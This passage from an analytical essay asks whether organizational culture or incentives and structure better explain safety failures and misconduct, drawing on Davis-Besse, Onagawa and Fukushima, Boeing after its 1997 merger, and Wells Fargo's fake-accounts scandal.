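But the same incentive can work against safety. Suppose a repair would keep the reactor shut for d days, and that skipping it brings a probability p of a breakdown that would shut it for D days. An owner who cares only about lost output should repair now if:

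d < p × D

The price of electricity doesn't affect the decision to repair, because every lost day costs the same. With a 10-day repair and a 200-day breakdown, repairing pays if the risk of a breakdown is above 5%. Engineers who think the risk is 10% will shut the reactor down, and engineers who think it is 1% will keep it running. A higher profit per day makes both groups surer of their decision but gives them no evidence about the actual risk. A shared habit of assuming the worst, or the best, about an odd reading could therefore determine whether the same incentive leads to a shutdown, which would make culture a moderator. The owner's calculation also leaves out most of the harm that a serious accident would do to other people.

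The sales don't separate the effect of incentives from that of management either. Many of the buyers ran several reactors and could bring in experienced managers, standard procedures and perhaps a different culture. Other reactors moved to an unregulated arm of the same company, as Commonwealth Edison's did in Illinois. If safety improved just as much at those reactors, incentives would be the likelier explanation for Hausman's result. If it improved only where new managers arrived, management or culture would probably explain more of it.

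### Inspectors from other plants

Every American plant, whether or not it has been sold, also answers to INPO. The utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they realized that a disaster at one plant could close them all. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each site about every two years and give it a score. The public doesn't see the scores, but the chief executives hear one another's at a private meeting.

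Insurance adds a financial reason to take the scores seriously. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the utilities own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the scores when it sets premiums. Since the members share losses, each has a financial interest in how carefully the others operate. Federal law also requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the responsible plant's liability cover.

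The premiums themselves are a weak incentive. When liability insurance cost an average of about $800,000 a year, a reactor's safety record could lower the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. At the average premium, a reactor with the best record paid about $400,000 a year less than one with the worst, which is less than half of what a large reactor can earn in a day. Chief executives may well be motivated more by the risk of embarrassment in front of their peers.

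INPO covers every plant, which may help explain why the plants are so alike and why culture scores varied much more within sites than between them, but can't explain why some plants are safer than others. In an industry without such a body, weak cultures might show up more clearly and do more damage.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented the best-known American near miss of recent decades, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 engineers at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina, found dangerous cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. That August the NRC asked other operators to look for similar cracks, and the operators of nearly all the plants at highest risk agreed to do so by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it next refuelled the reactor, in the spring. The NRC drafted an order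 to close the plant, then settled for a shutdown on 16 February 2002.

In March workers found a football-sized hole in the lid. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, about three eighths of an inch thick, still held in the pressurized water.

Warning signs had appeared for years. Rust-coloured deposits covered part of the lid in 2000, and workers had to keep changing air filters because fine rust clogged them so quickly. Since 1990 FirstEnergy and its predecessor had put off cutting openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean, although other plants of the same make had done so. Engineers believed that boric acid on such a hot surface would stay dry and do little harm, which in the rule above means they had set p close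 to zero. The shutdown that FirstEnergy had wanted to postpone by a few months lasted two years and cost about $600 million.

Davis-Besse and Oconee had the same regulator and reactors from the same manufacturer, so culture seems to explain their different responses. FirstEnergy's own investigators blamed managers who focused on production and did the minimum the rules required. But they also found that bonuses for senior managers rewarded production more than safety, and Hopkins would consider the bonuses the better explanation. No survey had compared the two plants' cultures before the discovery, and people study this case because it went badly wrong.

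The NRC rated Davis-Besse a good performer before the hole was discovered, so its records wouldn't have identified the plant in advance. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution lists it among the five plants with the most serious violations per reactor from 2000 to 2012, but that count includes violations that inspectors recorded because of the hole. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*, the agency changed its inspections after the discovery to better detect a weak safety culture.

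### Onagawa and Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck several Japanese nuclear plants. Onagawa, owned by the Tohoku Electric Power Company, was about 60 kilometres closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A tsunami of about 13 metres reached both. Onagawa's three reactors shut down safely, and people from the nearby town took shelter at the plant. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami flooded the backup generators and three reactors melted down.

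Both owners were large private utilities under the same national regulator. Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati, in a 2014 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, attributed the difference to Tohoku's stronger safety culture. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) also called the lack of a strong safety culture an important factor in the accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

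The height of the ground is a simpler explanation.

| Reactors | Owner | Height of site | Tsunami | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa 1–3 | Tohoku | 13.8 m | about 13 m | safe shutdown |
| Fukushima Daiichi 1–4 | TEPCO | 10 m | about 13 m | three meltdowns |
| Fukushima Daiichi 5–6 | TEPCO | 13 m | about 13 m | safe shutdown |
| Fukushima Daini 1–4 | TEPCO | 12 m | about 9 m | safe shutdown |

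(Onagawa's site had been 14.8 metres high, but the earthquake lowered the coast by about a metre.)

Seven of TEPCO's ten reactors at Fukushima avoided a meltdown, though one of them, Daiichi 4, had no fuel in it. The company's culture therefore can't fully explain the outcomes. Luck and the crews' skill also played a part. Reactors 5 and 6 at Daiichi shared a single surviving generator, which stood on higher ground and was cooled by air rather than seawater. At Daini, one outside power line still worked, and workers laid kilometres of heavy cable by hand to restart the cooling pumps. Onagawa also kept one outside line, and it had a close call when seawater got into the basement of one reactor building.

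Ryu and Meshkati could reply that culture decided how high each plant was built. TEPCO chose its site in the 1960s and dug the bluff there down from 35 metres above the sea to 10. This put the reactors on solid rock and made it cheaper to pump seawater up to them. Tohoku built higher largely because of Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president who sat on its planning committee. Colleagues thought 12 metres would be enough, but Hirai knew of a great tsunami in 869 and insisted on 14.8. He also wanted an intake that would keep the pumps supplied when the sea drew back before a wave.

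If Hirai had worked for TEPCO instead, the two plants' outcomes might have been reversed. That makes the height of Onagawa's site look like the result of one engineer's work rather than a company's culture, although Tohoku did listen to him. Tohoku also had a reason to listen that TEPCO lacked, because Onagawa lies on the Sanriku coast, where tsunamis in 1896 and 1933 had killed thousands of people, while the coast at Fukushima had seen nothing comparable in living memory. Once the site had been levelled, its height protected Onagawa regardless of what later employees believed.

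The companies' decisions after Hirai had gone are better evidence about culture. In the 1980s Tohoku raised its estimate of the largest likely tsunami at Onagawa from about 3 metres to 9.1 and strengthened the slope facing the sea. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami at Daiichi could reach 15.7 metres. Senior managers asked for more research, and the company had built no new defences by 2011.

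Acting on the new estimate was cheaper for Tohoku, however. Its plant already stood well above the estimate, so strengthening the slope was a modest job. TEPCO faced an expensive sea wall and awkward questions about whether Daiichi should keep running while the wall was built. It was also losing money because a 2007 earthquake had shut down Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its largest nuclear plant.

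## Did a merger change Boeing's culture or its incentives?

Tohoku and TEPCO were separate companies, so nobody could see how one company's managers would have run the other's plants. A merger comes closer to showing this because it can put one firm's executives in charge of another's factories. In 1997 Boeing took over its main domestic rival, McDonnell Douglas, and many people date Boeing's later troubles from that deal.

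In the usual account, engineers led Boeing before the merger and cared most about building excellent aircraft, while McDonnell Douglas cared more about financial results. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas but adopted its outlook, and this change is said to have caused Boeing's later problems. The 787 reached airlines more than three years late, and regulators grounded it in 2013 because its batteries overheated. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 that Boeing had delivered three months earlier.

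### Who ran Boeing after 1997

*Boeing 737 MAX*, by Larcker and Tayan, supports much of this account. Phil Condit remained Boeing's chief executive after the merger, but McDonnell Douglas's chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, became president and chief operating officer, and another McDonnell Douglas executive became finance chief. Stonecipher retired in 2002 and returned as chief executive the next year. When people said he had changed Boeing's culture, he replied that "that was the intent", because he wanted to run the company like a business rather than a great engineering firm. He was taking credit for the change in 2004, long before the MAX crashes, so hindsight can't have influenced what he said.

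Boeing's engineers and technical staff went on strike for 40 days in early 2000. They wanted better pay and benefits, but many also felt that the company no longer respected them. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, the home of its airliner business, to Chicago. An executive who led the move said the headquarters needed a neutral location, away from any of the company's main units. Larcker and Tayan think the move reduced communication between top executives and the leaders of the airliner business. The move was a change in structure, and the merger helps explain it, because the merger had made Boeing a much bigger defence contractor.

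It is less clear that the new outlook came from McDonnell Douglas. Stonecipher had run that company only since 1994 and had spent most of his career at General Electric. Jim McNerney, who became chief executive in 2005 and launched the MAX, came from 3M and General Electric. Boeing's board could hire cost-conscious executives without buying a competitor, as it did in 2005.

The old Boeing is also easy to idealize. McMillan's *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline* quotes a magazine article from 2000 that called Boeing "less a business than an association of engineers" and recalled how it had bet three fifths of its assets on the 707 airliner. The article describes technical daring rather than caution about hazards. The old Boeing also made deadly mistakes. In 1985 a Japan Airlines 747 crashed, killing 520 people, because Boeing technicians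 had incorrectly repaired its rear pressure bulkhead seven years earlier.

Some of the old engineering pride seems to have outlived the merger. In 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked whether it should require American aircraft makers to have safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling hazards. Boeing answered that it expected the benefits for itself to be small and that its main concern was to protect the effective systems it already had, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (2024). Employees told the same panel that the new system should not disturb existing ones. Boeing's confidence in itself resembles NASA's belief that it was a "perfect place", although firms also often resist regulation simply to save money.

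### What else changed

Competition increased at about the same time as the merger. Boeing sold roughly 70% of airliners in the early 1990s, but by the end of the decade its share of new orders had fallen below half as Europe's Airbus won customers. Boeing would have needed to cut costs even without the merger.

Shareholders also came to expect more cash. McMillan notes that American companies began spending more on buying back their own shares than on cash dividends in 1997, the year of the merger. Boeing has spent over $43 billion on buybacks since 2009, with the pace increasing from 2013. Buybacks tend to raise the share price, which benefits executives whose pay includes shares. But Boeing's large-scale buybacks started 12 years after the merger, when many other American firms were doing the same.

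Boeing also outsourced more, having suppliers design and build large sections of the 787. John Hart-Smith, an engineer who had joined Boeing from McDonnell Douglas, gave one of the clearest warnings against this. In 2001 he told colleagues that outsourcing would hand the profits to suppliers, citing McDonnell Douglas's experience with the DC-10 airliner.

Meanwhile, the FAA let Boeing do more of the certification work on its own aircraft. American regulators have delegated such work since the 1920s, but a 2005 rule expanded what whole organizations could do, and Boeing received its authorization in 2009. By the 2024 report, more than 1,000 people approved designs, witnessed tests or carried out inspections at Boeing on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries.

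Any of these changes might have made Boeing's aircraft less safe without a change in culture. But new leaders with a new outlook may have chosen the buybacks and the outsourcing, in which case the change in culture caused harm through those choices.

### What each account predicts

| | If the merger brought in a bad culture | If outside pressure was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | trouble follows the merger | trouble follows competition and investors' demands |
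| McDonnell Douglas before 1997 | similar failures | no special pattern |
| Airbus | fewer such failures under the same competition | similar failures |
| After changes to pay and oversight | old habits persist for years | conduct improves quickly |

The timing is weak evidence about the merger's effect. Boeing announced the 737 MAX 14 years after the merger, and a panel blew out of one 12 years after that. A culture may take that long to wear away, but if an explanation allows for a delay of any length, no timing could disprove it.

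McDonnell Douglas's record offers some support for the culture account. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 blew open over Ontario, but the pilots managed to land. The FAA agreed informally with the company on a fix instead of issuing a binding order. Two years later another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and 346 people died. With both the DC-10 and the MAX, the manufacturer knew about a dangerous weakness after the first accident, and the aircraft kept flying until the second. But the DC-10 accidents happened more than 20 years before the merger, and the Japan Airlines crash shows that Boeing's own record was also flawed.

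Airbus sold to the same airlines as Boeing and faced the same fuel prices, but its managers never faced the choice that led to the MAX, so we can't tell whether they would have made it differently. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that used 15% less fuel. Boeing couldn't easily do the same with its 737, which was two decades older and sat lower, leaving too little room under the wings for bigger engines. As at Onagawa, a physical difference from decades earlier mattered a great deal.

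### Pressure and silence on the 737 MAX

Airbus took more than 1,200 orders for the A320neo in 2011, and American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, said it would buy hundreds unless Boeing could offer something comparable. Boeing would need five to nine years to design, build and certify a new aircraft, compared with three to five for a modified 737. It chose the modification and mounted the engines further forward, which made the aircraft tend to pitch its nose up. Engineers therefore added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't recover.

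Incentives explain a lot of this. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Employees therefore had a strong reason to present changes as minor and to keep details out of training manuals. The executive in charge put clocks counting down to production milestones in meeting rooms. Engineers reported producing drawings at about twice the normal pace.

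Incentives explain less well why the MAX's software relied on a single sensor. The aircraft carried two sensors that measured its angle, but the software read only one at a time, although engineers had long insisted on backups for critical systems. Using both would have required more design and testing, but no extra sensor. Some employees had doubts about the aircraft, and one wrote that they wouldn't put their family on a MAX whose pilots had trained in the simulator. Employees with such doubts are in much the same position as the engineers with the corroded pipe, who speak up only if they expect others to back them. But nobody has comparable messages from Boeing in 1990, so we don't know whether its engineers would have been more outspoken.

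Congress's main investigation covered both explanations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) has sections called "Merging Companies – Changing Cultures" and "Competitive Pressure". According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the main factors the committee identified included production pressure, faulty assumptions about the design and a "culture of concealment".

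The House committee was harder on Boeing's engineers than the common account, which treats them as victims of the accountants. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), lists "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers" ahead of management's lack of transparency and the FAA's weak oversight. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

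### More than 250 interviews

After the crashes, Boeing made many of the reforms that Hopkins would recommend. Between 2019 and 2022 it set up a safety committee of the board, made all engineers report to the chief engineer, opened a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up, and appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. It also allowed the board to take back bonuses from executives whose negligence compromised safety.

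Congress then required the FAA to convene the expert panel, which began work in March 2023. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven employee surveys, conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, and issued 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found a gap between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees couldn't describe the company's safety culture efforts or their purpose, and awareness varied from site to site. Staff doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, would keep them anonymous. They preferred to tell their own managers about problems, but the panel couldn't establish whether anyone tracked what managers were told.

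Boeing employees had reason to be wary of reporting safety problems, because the managers who decided their pay and promotions could also end up investigating their reports. If employees who certified aircraft for the FAA made an unwelcome decision, managers could still penalize them when ranking staff for salaries and furloughs. For executives, product safety contributed 5 of the 116 points (about 4%) in the company performance score that set their 2022 annual bonuses. This evidence strongly supports Hopkins's view that Boeing should look first at structure and incentives.

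Another finding looks more like culture. Boeing had moved the engineers who certify its designs under new supervisors so that the people designing an aircraft couldn't pressure them. But some of these engineers had little or no contact with the new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones, which suggests that the formal reporting structure wasn't what sustained the habit. However, Boeing hadn't yet updated its written procedures to match the new structure, so perhaps the reorganization was just unfinished.

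The panel also traced the decline of Boeing's expertise in human factors, the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes with it. When Boeing designed the 757 and 767, its specialists worked closely together around Seattle, and the panel calls their work on cockpits the gold standard of the time. Reorganization, decentralization, downsizing and the headquarters move then weakened their influence. This is the most specific link between Boeing's decisions after the merger and a failure like the MAX, whose designers misjudged how pilots would react. These structural decisions caused a partly cultural loss, because the specialists shared knowledge that was hard to maintain once the company had scattered them.

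The interviews are limited as evidence about the merger. They took place about 26 years after it, when everyone knew about the crashes, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The law also required the panel to examine safety culture, and one member, Najmedin Meshkati, had earlier credited Onagawa's survival to its owner's safety culture. He told The Air Current that the findings applied to every company in safety-critical industries. If he is right, at least some of Boeing's problems can be explained without the merger.

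### Four missing bolts

The panel that blew out in January 2024 was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. Workers at the Renton factory had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to repair some rivets, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Someone closed it the next day without the bolts, and nobody had filled in the record that would have triggered an inspection.

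The full report, NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), attributes the accident to inadequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing's instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long and listed more cases where workers did not need the procedure than where they did. Boeing had substantively revised them 11 times in ten years, and each attempt to clarify them had made them more complicated.

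The workforce had also lost much of its experience. The factory's 737 production fell from about 52 a month before 2018 to fewer than ten at the low point of the pandemic, then recovered to between 30 and 38 shortly before the accident. To increase production again, Boeing hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The manager of the 737 programme said the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to 25% or 30% over a decade. Nobody at Boeing seems to have formally assessed the risk. A pandemic would have disrupted any aircraft maker, and Renton was a Boeing factory long before the merger, so the door plug accident is weak evidence that McDonnell Douglas's culture was to blame.

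The NTSB interviewed some production staff to find out whether Boeing's safety culture had played a part. Most said the pressure they felt was not undue, though a few feared reprisals for raising concerns. None of the roughly 15 people it asked could explain the safety management system, and most thought safety culture meant preventing workplace injuries, the same confusion that had misled BP. The board planned a much larger survey for 1 October 2024, but Boeing's machinists went on strike about two weeks before and stayed out for seven weeks. The board then gave up on the survey because the answers would no longer describe the factory as it was in September 2023. It concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture.

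### New leaders and looser oversight

Boeing has since changed its leadership, pay and suppliers. In 2024 it tied 60% of the annual bonus in its airliner business to safety and quality. Kelly Ortberg took over as chief executive that August and chose to work from Seattle. In December 2025 Boeing bought back the main operations of Spirit AeroSystems, the fuselage maker it had sold 20 years earlier. FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) states that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. The FAA is tracking Boeing's progress on them.

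NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in June 2025 that Ortberg had made many safety improvements but needed to do more (OPB, 2025). A year later, in Aviation Week's *Why Boeing’s CEO Sees The Next Narrowbody 'Moving To The Right'*, Ortberg saw the company's financial and cultural turnaround gaining momentum. Chief executives tend to judge their own turnarounds favorably. Boeing, like BP after Macondo, had also changed too many things at once for anyone to tell which changes worked.

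The FAA began to relax its oversight in July 2026, when it said Boeing could again certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as fit to fly (Scripps News, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes*, 2026). The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). Boeing also paid a $3.1 million fine for safety and production violations on the 737, as Ryan reported in September (*Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, 2026). That is less than 0.01% of what Boeing has spent on buybacks since 2009, so the fine itself is not much of an incentive.

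Boeing is also preparing to build more aircraft. An additional 737 production line cleared a regulatory hurdle in November 2026 but still needs to pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). The same month, the Transportation Department's inspector general began auditing how well the FAA oversees aircraft makers and their suppliers (Focal News, 2026, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*).

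Boeing now has more reason to hurry and more freedom to approve its own work, so the next few years will be a better test of whether its new habits last than the past two, when it was under close scrutiny. If defects per aircraft stay low, those habits probably have some effect independent of incentives and oversight. The NTSB has asked the FAA for an independent review of Boeing's safety culture, which could provide the baseline that was missing in 1997.

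### One merger and two manufacturers

To measure the effect of the 1997 merger, a researcher would start by counting defects per aircraft before and after it. FAA files are unlikely to help, because the agency normally destroys its records of violations five years after closing a case. Crashes are a poor substitute, because flying became much safer over the same decades and a simple count might even make the merger look beneficial. The two MAX crashes also shared a cause, so they are weaker evidence about the company than two unrelated failures would be.

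Comparing the change at Boeing with the change at Airbus, as the buyout study did with workplaces, could remove trends that affected both companies. Even with perfect data, the difference would include the effects of everything else that happened only to Boeing, such as its buybacks and the problem of fitting new engines to a low aircraft. The difference could also be due to chance. If the merger had no effect and the two companies were equally likely to get worse, there would be a 50% chance that Boeing did worse than Airbus. With N similar companies, the merged one would do worst with probability 1/N. A researcher would therefore need at least 20 companies to reach the usual 5% significance level, but only two have built most of the world's large airliners since 1997.

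Comparisons within Boeing might be more useful. The expert panel recommended measuring how well employees at each site understood the company's safety culture efforts. With such measurements from 1997 onwards, researchers could have checked whether attitudes changed first in the units where McDonnell Douglas managers took charge. The experimenters who merged student firms in the laboratory had a full record of both sides before the merger and could see exactly what changed. Boeing's leaders set out to change the culture, and they changed the structure and incentives in the same direction. We don't know what an unmerged Boeing would have done in 2011, when American Airlines was about to buy hundreds of aircraft from Airbus.

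## Was Wells Fargo's fraud caused by culture or by sales targets?

Boeing's record can't show what changed its conduct, because the company had too few crashes and no early surveys. Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, left a much better record. For years its branch staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and the bank counted allegations, dismissals and unused accounts by region and quarter. The misconduct was common enough to compare across places and years. The comparison with accidents isn't perfect, because a banker who forges a signature knows it is wrong. But as at BP and Boeing, demanding targets combined with local habits and senior managers who disliked bad news.

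### How the scheme worked

Branch staff had daily goals for selling products such as checking and savings accounts and debit cards. Some who were falling short opened accounts in customers' names without permission, forging signatures or entering false phone numbers so the customers wouldn't find out. An account often earned full credit only if it had money in it, so some staff moved money into it from the customer's other accounts, a practice known as simulated funding. One branch manager's relatives had 81 accounts between them, including 24 in the name of a teenage daughter.

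In September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million over as many as 2.1 million unauthorized accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. It later found another 1.4 million suspect accounts. Much of the total is an estimate, because consultants looked for suspicious transaction patterns and couldn't always tell whether a customer had agreed to an account. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of February 2020, part of a $3 billion settlement, the bank admitted that it had referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation between 2011 and 2016 and had dismissed over 5,300, almost all from branches.

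### Bad employees or bad goals?

John Stumpf, the chief executive, blamed a few bad employees. After the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank over its sales practices in May 2015, he wrote to a colleague that only about 1% of staff lost their jobs for gaming the system and that the problem was "not systemic." That month Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, and other managers told a committee of directors that the cause was intentional misconduct, not sales goals or pay.

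But the 1% counted only the people caught in a single year. If the problem had been a few bad employees, dismissing them should have reduced it. Instead, dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct rose from 935 in 2011 to 1,293 in 2014, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

Wells Fargo's independent directors, who hired a law firm to investigate, concluded in the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) that the root cause was a distortion of the branches' "sales culture and performance management system", combined with aggressive management. This finding includes both culture and incentives, but *Trade-offs in Firm Culture* (2018), by Sull, Kang and colleagues, quoted it only as far as "sales culture". *The Close Relationship Between Management Practices and Corporate Culture*, a later paper by three of the same researchers (Sull, Kang and Thompson),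 quoted the full phrase. In its survey of managers at 370 organizations, good management practices and healthy cultures usually went together. The researchers suspect that practices influence culture more than the reverse, but concede that a single survey can't establish this.

The directors had a stake in the findings of their investigation, which they published two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep them. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, called the investigation a failure. Tolstedt, whom the directors blamed heavily, followed her lawyers' advice and declined to be interviewed. But in the facts it later admitted to prosecutors, the bank also attributed the fraud mainly to excessive goals and the pressure to meet them.

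Dismissed employees said much the same. The law firm read 1,341 files on people who had lost their jobs or resigned, and found that these employees often mentioned sales pressure but rarely mentioned bonuses. The bonuses were small: in early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Over 60 working days, the difference works out to about $2.30 for each extra sale.

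Fear of dismissal is an incentive, as pay is, so "pressure rather than pay" is not a purely cultural explanation. The strength of that incentive depended partly on what employees believed. Witnesses said the bank sometimes dismissed people for missing goals, but the law firm couldn't establish how many. New employees probably judged the risk from what managers and colleagues told them, so a shared belief may have made the threat more powerful than the bank's actual practice did.

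### Los Angeles, Arizona and Florida

All the regions answered to Tolstedt and worked under broadly the same system of goals and rankings, but some had much more misconduct than others. Until 2013, California and Arizona had considerably more suspected simulated funding per employee than other states.

Pam Conboy took over Arizona in 2007 and raised it from last to first in the bank's sales rankings within two years. Managers there held several calls a day about sales. The bank already ran a yearly sales drive called Jump into January, and Arizona added Fly into February and March into March. Tolstedt held Conboy up as a model and sent other regional leaders to study her methods, but witnesses said many regions didn't adopt them. Regional leaders therefore had some choice about how to pursue their goals.

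Another manager, Shelley Freeman, ran Los Angeles until 2009 and then moved to Florida, which allows a rough test of how much a leader mattered. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed a gauntlet that other managers ran down to write their sales on a whiteboard. Until she left, customers there funded a smaller share of their new accounts than customers across the bank. Afterwards, the Los Angeles share was consistently above average. By September 2012, Florida's share was about 71%, compared with 77% for the whole bank.

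This suggests that local leadership made a difference, but the directors give no figure for Florida before Freeman arrived. Los Angeles also became the centre of the simulated funding scandal in 2013, four years after she left. (Its improvement wasn't just an effect of simulated funding, because the trend was the same without the suspect accounts.)

The regions' goals also differed. Sales on the West Coast had grown quickly, and senior managers were determined to keep them growing. Some regional leaders thought this contributed to the misconduct there. So culture can't explain all of the difference between California and a region with less misconduct.

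Habits also spread at Wells Fargo when some employees moved and kept their old conduct. One manager on the East Coast had learned on the West Coast to present extra products as if they came with an account. At the Italian bank, by contrast, employees who moved tended to adopt the conduct of their new branch.

### When the goals went up and down

The bank based each year's goals on the previous year's sales, including accounts that nobody wanted. An invented example shows how this could increase misconduct without any change in people's values. Suppose a branch can honestly sell 100 accounts a year, and its goal starts at 100 and rises by 5% a year. If it always meets the goal, the share of unwanted or fake accounts after t years is:

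1 − 1/1.05ᵗ

That is 22% after five years and 39% after ten. A branch could also miss its goal. Managers called their targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. The goals forced people to choose between falling short and selling accounts that customers didn't want, and local habits could affect their choice.

The bank also raised daily targets every January. In each year from 2008, customers funded a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than of those opened in an average month. A bank's culture is unlikely to get worse every January and then recover, so this is good evidence that the targets affected conduct. The drop may also have other seasonal causes, such as customers having less money after Christmas. Bankers held back some December accounts to count in January, but if those accounts were genuine, they should have raised January's funded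 share.

Over the longer term, conduct got worse as goals became harder to meet and improved after the bank began to lower them.

| Measure | Early figure | Worst figure | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new accounts that customers funded | about 90% (2005) | below 80% (2012) | above 95% |
| Allegations of sales misconduct per quarter | 288 (spring 2007) | 1,469 (late 2013) | 958 (early 2016) |
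| Resulting dismissals and resignations per quarter | 61 (spring 2007) | 447 (late 2013) | 162 (early 2016) |

The improvement began before the bank abolished its sales goals in October 2016. It had lowered them slightly for 2013 and again for 2014, but they were still out of reach. Meanwhile, the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices, and the bank improved its monitoring and gave more weight to the quality of sales when it set bonuses. Any of these could have helped. The bank also paused some of its monitoring in late 2013 and early 2014, so dismissals may have fallen partly because it caught fewer people. But suspected simulated funding, which consultants later identified from account records, also fell steadily from late 2013 until mid-2015, so much of the improvement was probably real.

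The directors' figures show that much of the misconduct could stop without a new workforce or a long campaign to change attitudes, as Hopkins would expect. The figures end in 2016, so they don't show the effect of abolishing the goals.

### Did other banks do the same?

After the scandal, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, reviewed more than 40 other banks. It examined 500 million to 600 million new accounts, according to American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses*, and found about 20,000 that staff had opened in questionable circumstances. Reports of the comptroller's testimony differ on what share of these lacked the customer's permission. Reg Report's *Otting* (2018) gives it as less than 20%, and The Hill's *Bank regulator* as less than half.

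Even if all 20,000 were unauthorized, Wells Fargo's original figure of 2.1 million would be about 100 times as large, and it came from a single bank. The regulator may have counted differently, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The problems at the other banks had some of the same causes, though. CBS News' *Wells Fargo Isn't The Only Bank With Fake Accounts, Regulators Say* reports that the causes included short-term sales promotions without adequate controls, which sound much like Jump into January. The regulator didn't publish its detailed results, which American Banker's *Public deserves to know results of OCC sales practices inquiry* criticized. Without them, outsiders can't compare the banks' sales goals. Incentives could explain most of the gap if the other banks had easier goals, but if their goals were just as hard, Wells Fargo's culture or its controls must have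 made a large difference.

In August 2004 a manager in Wells Fargo's investigations unit wrote that staff felt they couldn't meet their sales goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs. He reported that two similar banks that had faced the problem earlier had revised their incentive schemes and then dismissed far fewer people for such misconduct. He recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing its goals, which it did 12 years later.

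Tolstedt may not have seen this memo, because a summary she received that December left out its contents. But in an email to Stumpf that year, she wrote that rewarding bankers for sales per day alone was "asking for trouble". By 2012 several of her regional leaders were telling her that the goals were too high and led to misconduct.

Her reasons for keeping the goals seem to have been partly financial. Wells Fargo regularly told investors how many products its average household had, and growth in that number affected some executives' pay. But the fake accounts added little to it. The directors' consultants calculated that removing every unfunded or suspect account would have lowered the average, then about six, by at most 0.04. Products that customers had accepted but didn't use added more. Managers estimated that as many as 10% of the accounts in the figure had been inactive for a year.

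Tolstedt and her closest colleagues also believed in the sales model. Her head of planning thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. The emphasis on selling more products to existing customers came from Norwest, a bank that merged with Wells Fargo in 1998, and years of good results had strengthened managers' faith in it. This belief helps explain why they treated fake accounts as an expected side effect of the model, though their pay gave them a reason to keep believing in it.

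### A division that policed itself

Norwest also brought a decentralized structure, with the motto "run it like you own it". The branches' risk officer and head of human resources both reported to Tolstedt. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer of the whole bank, could question her but couldn't order her to change anything. When Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast, told him about the sales pressure in 2012, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him.

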